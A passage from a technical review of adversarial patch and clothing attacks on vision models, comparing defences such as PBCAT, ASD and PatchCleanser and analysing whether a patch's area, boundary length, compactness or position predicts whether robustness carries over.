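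The detector trained on random sub-squares helps to separate the effect of an irregular outline from the effect of using the gradient to choose sub-squares. Its training regions were just as broken up, but the gradient didn't guide their selection. Compared with training on full squares, this lowered average precision by 10.7 points against AdvTexture and raised it by 27.5 points against AdvCaT. The irregular outline may therefore explain much of PBCAT's gain on AdvCaT, but the gain on AdvTexture depends on which sub-squares are chosen.

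Another experiment varied the number of pieces while keeping their total area the same. With 16 pieces, 64 pieces and pixel-sized pieces, average precision was 46.2, 56.4 and 59.4 against AdvCaT, and 50.8, 60.2 and 20.4 against AdvTexture. Making the training regions more irregular therefore kept improving robustness to AdvCaT, but robustness to AdvTexture improved at first and then dropped sharply. Piece size also affects how precisely the attack can select sensitive pixels, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of outline either.

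The method is also sensitive to the proportion of sub-squares kept. Keeping 30% or 70% instead of half lowered average precision against AdvTexture from 60.2 to 43.7 and 19.0, respectively. Li and colleagues compared these settings on the same attacks they used for the main results. The clothing was absent from training, but it may have influenced their choice of settings, which would make the main results somewhat optimistic.

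### Larger squares are a problem of their own

Enlarging a patch can defeat a defence even when the patch's shape and resolution stay the same. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested FNC, a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the detector, against square patches of different sizes, all with a resolution of 300 × 300 pixels. At the normal size, FNC kept average precision above 53, compared with 37.3 without a defence. When the square's sides were 1.5 times as long, FNC no longer gave a noticeable advantage against a patch designed to beat it.

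Whole-image training has a similar weakness. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a detector trained this way scored 55.5 against AdvPatch but only 9.6 against AdvTshirt, a larger rectangular patch on a shirt. It scored higher against AdvTexture (29.1) and AdvCaT (39.6), although those patterns cover all the clothing. AdvTexture must repeat and AdvCaT must look like camouflage, whereas the rectangle can have any pattern. An attack evidently doesn't need an irregular outline to defeat this detector.

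Larger training patches did not improve resistance to adversarial clothing in tests by Li and colleagues. With 16 sub-squares, making the side of the training square 1.5 times as long raised average precision from 78.3 to 80.4 against AdvPatch but lowered it from 50.8 to 49.1 against AdvTexture and from 46.2 to 38.5 against AdvCaT. Doubling the side lowered the AdvPatch score to 63.4 and the AdvTexture score to 24.6. Li and colleagues suspect that such large patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from. In a box 2.5 times as tall as it is wide, a square of that size would be wider than the box.

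This is the practical reason for using a faint change to the whole image, which covers as much of a person as clothing does but leaves the person recognizable.

### A defence that looks for strong contrasts

Zhang, Chang and colleagues propose Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), which blurs suspicious parts of an image and then passes it to a detector. The detector's adversarial training uses perturbations of the whole image, not patches.

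To find those parts, ASD converts the image to shades of grey and divides it into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. For a block with brightness a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, it computes

½(b + d − a − c), ½(c + d − a − b) and ½(a + d − b − c)

which measure contrast from left to right, from top to bottom and along the diagonals. It also computes ½(a + b + c + d) for each block and repeats the process on these values to find coarser patterns. Where the combined contrast exceeds a threshold, it blurs the image. Because the right level of detail depends on a person's size, ASD runs the detector on four versions of each image and merges the results. This raises the processing time from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image.

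The table compares average precision under ASD and PBCAT. The figures come from separate papers, but a rough comparison is reasonable because the two papers' results for whole-image training alone differ by at most 1.5 points on Faster R-CNN and FCOS. FCOS is a simpler, one-stage detector, and DN-DETR uses a transformer.

| Detector and defence | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
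| Faster R-CNN, PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, ASD | 88.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| FCOS, ASD | 77.5 | 66.6 | 31.8 |
| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

ASD does better in five of the six direct comparisons. PBCAT's results also vary widely between detectors. AdvTexture does more damage than AdvCaT on DN-DETR but less on FCOS, so how well PBCAT works depends on the detector as well as the texture.

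The two parts of ASD depend on each other. With the blurring step but no whole-image training, Faster R-CNN had an average precision of only 15.9 against AdvTexture and 4.7 against AdvCaT. Zhang, Chang and colleagues argue that a pattern with too little contrast for ASD to detect must also be faint, and that whole-image training covers faint changes. But they prove only the reverse, that a faint change produces little contrast. A large block of one colour can differ greatly from the original image and still have no contrast inside it. Camouflage contains many such blocks, which may be why adding ASD to whole-image training gained 41.0 points against AdvTexture but only 15.1 against AdvCaT.

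### PBCAT still lacks an independent test

No other group appears to have published a test of PBCAT. The ASD paper leaves it out, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested nine other defences against adversarial clothing but not PBCAT. Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University co-wrote the AdvTexture, AdvCaT, PBCAT and ASD papers, so much of this evidence comes from one research group.

The most useful test would use a texture without AdvTexture's repetition or AdvCaT's limited colours. Zhang, Hu and colleagues optimised every pixel of the clothing separately and lowered the average precision of a Faster R-CNN with whole-image training to 5.97, compared with 93.72 for a random texture. Such training achieves 30 to 40 against AdvTexture and AdvCaT. PBCAT may also lose much of its accuracy against this kind of texture.

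The existing video test is too easy to answer this question. Li and colleagues report that PBCAT found people in most frames of four videos of printed AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothing. But whole-image training alone scored 99.0 and 100 on similar videos in the ASD tests, where the clothes had been designed to fool an undefended detector. Clothes designed against the defended detector fool it far more often. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested printed clothes against a detector with whole-image training, and the attack success rate was 5.47% for clothes designed against the undefended detector and 76.56% for clothes designed against the defended one.

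## Which properties of a shape predict whether protection carries over?

No single property of a shape predicts whether protection carries over on every network. On VGGFace, the area of the attack region predicts fairly well whether DOA's protection holds, but on FaceNet the same kind of training produced the opposite ranking of shapes. A long boundary lets an attacker disturb more of a network's units, and some certified defences must account for this. It is much less clear whether boundary length matters for a network trained with DOA.

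### Measuring the shapes

Five properties of a shape could matter. The area A is the number of pixels the shape covers. The boundary length P is the total length of its edges, including the edges of any holes. Compactness, 4πA/P², combines the two and equals 1 for a circle, 0.785 for a square and nearly 0 for a thin line. The fourth property is the size of the smallest upright rectangle that contains the whole shape, which measures how far the shape extends. The fifth is the shape's position on the face or object.

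Wu and colleagues give the area of their eyeglass frames, about 3,261 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, but not the other measurements. The table therefore uses a simplified drawing of 3,240 pixels, with two rectangular rims, each 56 pixels wide, 40 high and 10 thick, joined by a bridge of 20 × 10 pixels. A straight band 10 pixels wide with the same area as the real frames would have a compactness of 0.09, close to the drawing's 0.10.

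The heart and the stickers are approximations too. The heart has the simplified outline used earlier to estimate its size, and the stickers are three separate squares of 58 × 58 pixels.

| Region | Area, pixels | Share of image | Boundary, pixels | Compactness | Enclosing rectangle | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training rectangle | 5,000 | 10.0% | 300 | 0.70 | 100 × 50 | anywhere |
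| Training square | 4,900 | 9.8% | 280 | 0.79 | 70 × 70 | anywhere |
| Eyeglass frames (approximate) | 3,240 | 6.5% | 628 | 0.10 | 132 × 40 | around the eyes |
| Heart (approximate) | 4,014 | 8.0% | 244 | 0.85 | 81 × 74 | on the face |
| Three stickers (approximate) | 10,092 | 20.1% | 696 | 0.26 | much of the face | forehead and cheeks |
| Face mask, before bending | 12,800 | 25.5% | 480 | 0.70 | 160 × 80 | lower face |

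The frames cover less area than the training rectangle but have twice its boundary length. The heart is more compact than either training shape. The face mask has a larger area than the 100 × 50 rectangle but the same 2:1 proportions, so it is equally compact.

### Why boundary length could matter

In the early layers of a convolutional network, as in BagCert, each unit depends only on a small window of the image, so a patch can change the unit's value only by touching that window. The number of windows a patch touches is therefore a rough measure of how much of the network the attacker can disturb.

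Suppose the windows are squares of side s, with one at every pixel position. A window overlaps a region of width a in a + s − 1 horizontal positions, and a region of height b in b + s − 1 vertical positions. An a × b rectangle therefore touches

(a + s − 1)(b + s − 1) = ab + (s − 1)(a + b) + (s − 1)²

windows. Here ab is the area and a + b is half the boundary length, so the count equals

area + (s − 1) × half the boundary + (s − 1)²

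If the windows are one pixel wide (s = 1), only the shape's area matters. As the windows get larger, the shape's boundary adds more to the number of windows it touches. With s = 5, a 5 × 5 square touches 9 × 9 = 81 windows, while a 1 × 25 line touches 5 × 29 = 145. Both shapes cover 25 pixels, but the line can disturb 79% more units. These counts assume that windows can extend past the edge of the image.

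For solid shapes, the important quantity is really width plus height. If every row and every column of a region is a single unbroken run of pixels, it touches

A + (s − 1)(width + height) + (s − 1)²

windows. A 25-pixel diamond with rows of 1, 3, 5, 7, 5, 3 and 1 pixels is 7 pixels wide and 7 high, so it touches 25 + 4 × 14 + 16 = 97 windows. Making the outline more jagged adds nothing unless the shape also becomes wider or taller. This makes the enclosing rectangle a better guide than boundary length for such shapes.

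The formula fits the finding that the proportions of DOA's training rectangle hardly mattered on faces. With s = 32, the 100 × 50 rectangle touches 131 × 81 = 10,611 windows and the 70 × 70 square touches 101² = 10,201, a difference of 4%.

It is a hypothesis that touching more windows does more damage to adversarially trained networks. DOA does not limit how later layers use the disturbed units, and its training may teach those layers to ignore many of them. The windows also grow from layer to layer. Deep in a network such as VGGFace, they cover so much of the image that almost any region touches nearly all of them, so boundary length could matter only in the earlier layers.

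### Eyeglass frames and their lens holes

The boundary formula works for frames only when the windows are small. The table compares the true counts with those the formula gives from the frames' area and full boundary length.

| Side of the window | 100 × 50 rectangle | 70 × 70 square | Frames, true count | Frames, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,616 | 5,476 | 4,480 | 4,512 |
| 15 | 7,296 | 7,056 | 7,440 | 7,832 |
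| 32 | 10,611 | 10,201 | 11,573 | 13,935 |
| 64 | 18,419 | 17,689 | 20,085 | 26,991 |

Each lens hole in the drawing measures 36 × 20 pixels. A 5 × 5 window can fit inside a hole without touching the rim, so the hole protects some units. A window with a side longer than 20 pixels touches the rim wherever it is placed over the lens, so the frames touch exactly as many windows as a solid plate of 132 × 40 pixels. The formula still includes the inner edges, so its result is 20% too high at s = 32 and 34% too high at s = 64.

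The frames have a third fewer pixels than the training rectangle, so they touch fewer units when the windows are small. From s = 14 upwards they touch more, but only 9% more at s = 32. If the window count were all that mattered, a network that withstood the training rectangle should do nearly as well against frames. VGGFace did, but other networks did not.

### Where the count decides the guarantee

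For some certified defences, the number of windows a shape touches determines what the defender can prove. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, built a model that classifies each s × s block of the image using only the pixels in that block. It then combines the results by voting, much as BagCert does with its windows. The blocks wrap around the edges, so an h × w image has hw of them.

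An m × m patch touches (m + s − 1)² blocks. Each of them can again cost the correct class one vote and give a rival one, so the answer is certain to stay the same if, apart from a rule for ties,

votes for the correct class ≥ votes for any rival + 2(m + s − 1)²

With s = 5 on a 32 × 32 image, the correct class must lead by 162 of the 1,024 possible votes to withstand a 5 × 5 square. By the same argument, it must lead by 290 to withstand a 25-pixel line.

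Shape matters here because the classifier uses neighbouring pixels together. Levine and Feizi illustrate this with a 3 × 3 patch on an 8 × 8 image. If a classifier uses four pixels chosen independently, at least one falls in the patch 46% of the time, and that chance depends only on the patch's area. Using a 2 × 2 block instead lowers the chance to 25%, but the chance then also depends on how the patch's nine pixels are arranged.

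Their best version uses full-height columns instead of blocks. It certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 5 × 5 squares, compared with 30.3% for the interval method of Chiang and colleagues. The columns are four pixels wide, so the square touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 columns, and the correct class therefore needs a lead of 16 votes.

With columns, a line's direction can determine whether certification is possible, even when its area, boundary length and compactness stay the same. An upright 25-pixel line touches four columns and requires a lead of 8 votes, half the lead required for the square. A horizontal 25-pixel line touches 28 columns and would require a lead of 56, but there are only 32 votes, so the method can never certify an image against it. This is why the strip-based method in the BagCert comparison did so badly against wide, flat patches.

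Image content also matters. When Levine and Feizi used rows instead of columns on handwritten digits, certified accuracy against the same squares fell from 53.2% to 45.3%. A square touches as many rows as columns, so its shape cannot explain the difference.

*Filtered-ViT* (2025) objects that such guarantees rest on assumptions about patch size and placement that often fail in practice, for example with irregular or scattered artefacts in medical images. Newer certified defences still commonly assume a single solid square, as in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) and *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

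One exception is *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025), which analyses a stop sign with a jagged triangle of brighter pixels that imitates a sunbeam. The method proves a growing share of the permitted images safe, up to a target of 90%. But the triangle has a fixed position and its pixels can only become brighter, so the test is much easier than one where a patch can appear anywhere and in any colours.

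### PatchCleanser covers many shapes with six rectangles

PatchCleanser's guarantee depends on whether the attack region fits inside a blanked-out block. The defender blanks out one block at a time, classifies each resulting image, and accepts the answer if they all agree. Otherwise, the defender takes each image whose answer differs from the majority and tries blanking out every possible second block. If that image's answer never changes, the defender accepts it. If no minority answer passes this test, the defender accepts the majority answer.

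Xiang and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the right answer under every permitted attack if every attack region fits inside at least one block and the classifier labels the clean image correctly whichever two blocks are blank.

Their main tests use square patches, but they also allow the attacker any rectangle that covers up to 1% of a 224 × 224 image. That includes thousands of shapes, from nearly square patches to thin strips across the whole image. Six rectangles are enough to cover them all, with height given first:

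5 × 224, 12 × 83, 23 × 38, 39 × 20, 84 × 12 and 224 × 5

The proof is by cases on the rectangle's height. One per cent of the image is just under 502 pixels, so a rectangle at least 13 pixels high can be at most 38 pixels wide. Every permitted rectangle between 13 and 23 pixels high therefore fits inside the 23 × 38 rectangle. The same reasoning works for the other heights.

Covering more shapes or allowing two separate patches lowers certified accuracy. The table gives the percentages for 500 randomly chosen images from each dataset. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

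| Attack regions covered | ImageNette | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 96.6 | 68.2 | 92.6 |
| Any one rectangle, up to 1% | 91.8 | 49.8 | 82.6 |
| One square, 2% | 95.6 | 63.2 | 91.2 |
| Two squares, 1% each | 89.2 | 45.8 | 76.6 |

For this defence, uncertainty about the shape can lower certified accuracy more than a threefold increase in area does. On ImageNet, allowing any rectangle lowers it by 18.4 percentage points, and replacing one 2% square with two 1% squares lowers it by 17.4, even though the total area stays the same. Tripling the area of a single square from 1% to 3% lowered certified accuracy only from 66.4% to 59.0% on the full ImageNet test set.

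The size of the blocks probably explains much of the loss. To save time, the defender moves each block s pixels at a time and makes it s − 1 pixels taller and wider, so that at least one position covers the whole patch. A block for an a × b region therefore has (a + s − 1)(b + s − 1) pixels, the same expression as the window count.

By default, Xiang and colleagues use six block positions along each side of the image, so a 22 × 22 square needs a block of 55 × 55 pixels. With the same setting, a thin 5 × 224 strip would need a block of 41 × 224, or 18% of the image. One horizontal and one vertical block of this size would together hide a third of the image, while two of the square blocks would hide at most 12%. The classifier has to give the right answer in both cases.

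These results show the tradeoff involved in a guarantee that covers the whole set of rectangles, but not which rectangle is most harmful to an ordinary or DOA-trained classifier.

### How well each property fits the results

Area is the best-supported predictor in the tests of VGGFace with DOA. The network withstood frames and stickers much better than face masks, and its accuracy against square patches collapsed when they reached about the size of a face mask. *Area is all you need* (2023) also identifies total area as the larger factor in how well a patch works against undefended object detectors. But it reports that a patch optimised for small sizes did worse when enlarged, so more area does not always help the attacker.

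An occlusion's position can matter more than its area. Tong and colleagues put their stickers on the forehead and cheeks because they considered these regions less important for recognition than the region around the eyes. The stickers cover three times as many pixels as the frames, but when the attacker knew neither the architecture nor the training data, the stickers fooled the undefended VGGFace on only 5% of photographs, compared with 23% for the frames. On FaceNet, the rates were 1% and 13%. In white-box attacks, both succeeded almost every time, so position may matter less when the attacker can tailor the pattern to the network.

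FaceNet with DOA contradicts the area rule, because it resisted face masks, the largest of the three objects, better than it resisted frames or stickers. Compactness fits this result, since it is 0.70 for the mask, 0.26 for the stickers and 0.10 for the frames. But compactness doesn't fit the results for VGGFace, which withstood the stickers and frames and failed against the mask.

Tong and colleagues used the same objects in the same places on both networks, so the reversal also rules out predicting protection from the attack region alone, even with all five properties combined.

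Boundary length predicts the loss of protection well on handwritten digits. A 25-pixel square, diamond and line touch 81, 97 and 145 windows at s = 5, and the certified accuracy Chiang and colleagues reported fell in the same order. But on CIFAR-10, the line lowered certified accuracy by only 1.3 points. The first layers of both networks use 3 × 3 windows, of which the square touches 49 and the line 81, so the same difference in counts accompanied a large loss on handwritten digits and almost none on CIFAR-10.

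The edge of the image makes this harder to explain. If windows must lie entirely inside the image, a 5-pixel window has only 24 horizontal positions on a 28-pixel-wide digit image and 28 on a CIFAR-10 image. The line touches at most 120 windows on a digit image and 140 on a CIFAR-10 image, so the boundary rule predicts a larger loss on CIFAR-10.

Zhong and Liu's adversarially trained classifiers provide stronger evidence against the geometric rules. On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained on scattered pixels was about twice as accurate against a full row of 32 pixels as against a 5 × 5 square. The row has more area, a longer boundary, lower compactness and a wider enclosing rectangle, so all four rules predict that it would do more damage. The classifier was not trained on rectangles, but this is one of the few direct comparisons of a line and a square on an adversarially trained network.

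The evidence on compactness from undefended infrared detectors conflicts. Wei and colleagues tested patches with learnable shapes and locations. The attack succeeded on 99.6% of images when scattered pixels were not penalized and on 93.6% when they were. Scattering may therefore help the attacker a little, although the patch area could also have changed.

By contrast, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* compared simple shapes of the same size and found that the circle, the most compact, impaired infrared detection the most. It lowered average precision by 42.3%, compared with 4.1% for a square. Rotating a 2:1 rectangle by 90 degrees changed the drop from 0.8% to 8.9%, although its area, boundary length and compactness stayed the same.

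The table brings together the main evidence on each property.

| Property | Prediction | Results that fit | Results that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Larger regions do more damage | VGGFace with DOA withstood frames and stickers but not face masks | FaceNet with DOA withstood face masks better than the two smaller objects |
| Boundary length | Longer boundaries do more damage | Certified accuracy on digits fell from squares to diamonds to lines | Lines cost almost nothing on CIFAR-10, and VGGFace with DOA withstood frames |
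| Compactness | Thin or broken-up regions do more damage | FaceNet with DOA was weaker against frames and stickers than against face masks | VGGFace with DOA showed the opposite pattern |
| Enclosing rectangle | Regions that reach beyond the training rectangle do more damage | PatchCleanser and column voting lose certified accuracy on long shapes | VGGFace with DOA withstood frames, which reach well beyond it |
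| Position | Regions in sensitive or untrained places do more damage | Rao and colleagues' fixed-position training failed when the square moved | Stickers on less important areas still did well against FaceNet with DOA |

The effect of position is the hardest to judge because it depends on what the network has learned. The tests with blanked-out glasses on MobileFaceNet showed that the amount of facial information a region hides is a poor predictor of how much damage an attack there can do.

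### Separating the properties

No published study appears to vary these properties independently on a network trained with DOA. Usually several change at once. For example, eyeglass frames cover less area than the training rectangle, have twice the boundary length, need a wider rectangle to enclose them and stay in a fixed position.

A chequerboard attack could isolate the effect of boundary length. The attacker would divide a 100 × 100 pixel square into equal square blocks and colour every other one. With blocks 50, 25 or 10 pixels wide, the attack region always has 5,000 pixels, the same enclosing rectangle and the same centre, but its boundary grows from 400 to 800 to 2,000 pixels. If accuracy fell steadily as the blocks became smaller, on a network known to withstand the 100 × 50 rectangle, boundary length would be a likely cause.

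Even this test could not separate boundary length from compactness, because at a fixed area each determines the other. Separating them would require regions of different sizes. Li and colleagues varied the number of pieces while keeping the total area fixed, but only in the training patches of a person detector, which they tested on clothing. Their results differed between the two textures, so the chequerboard test would need several kinds of pattern as well as several networks.
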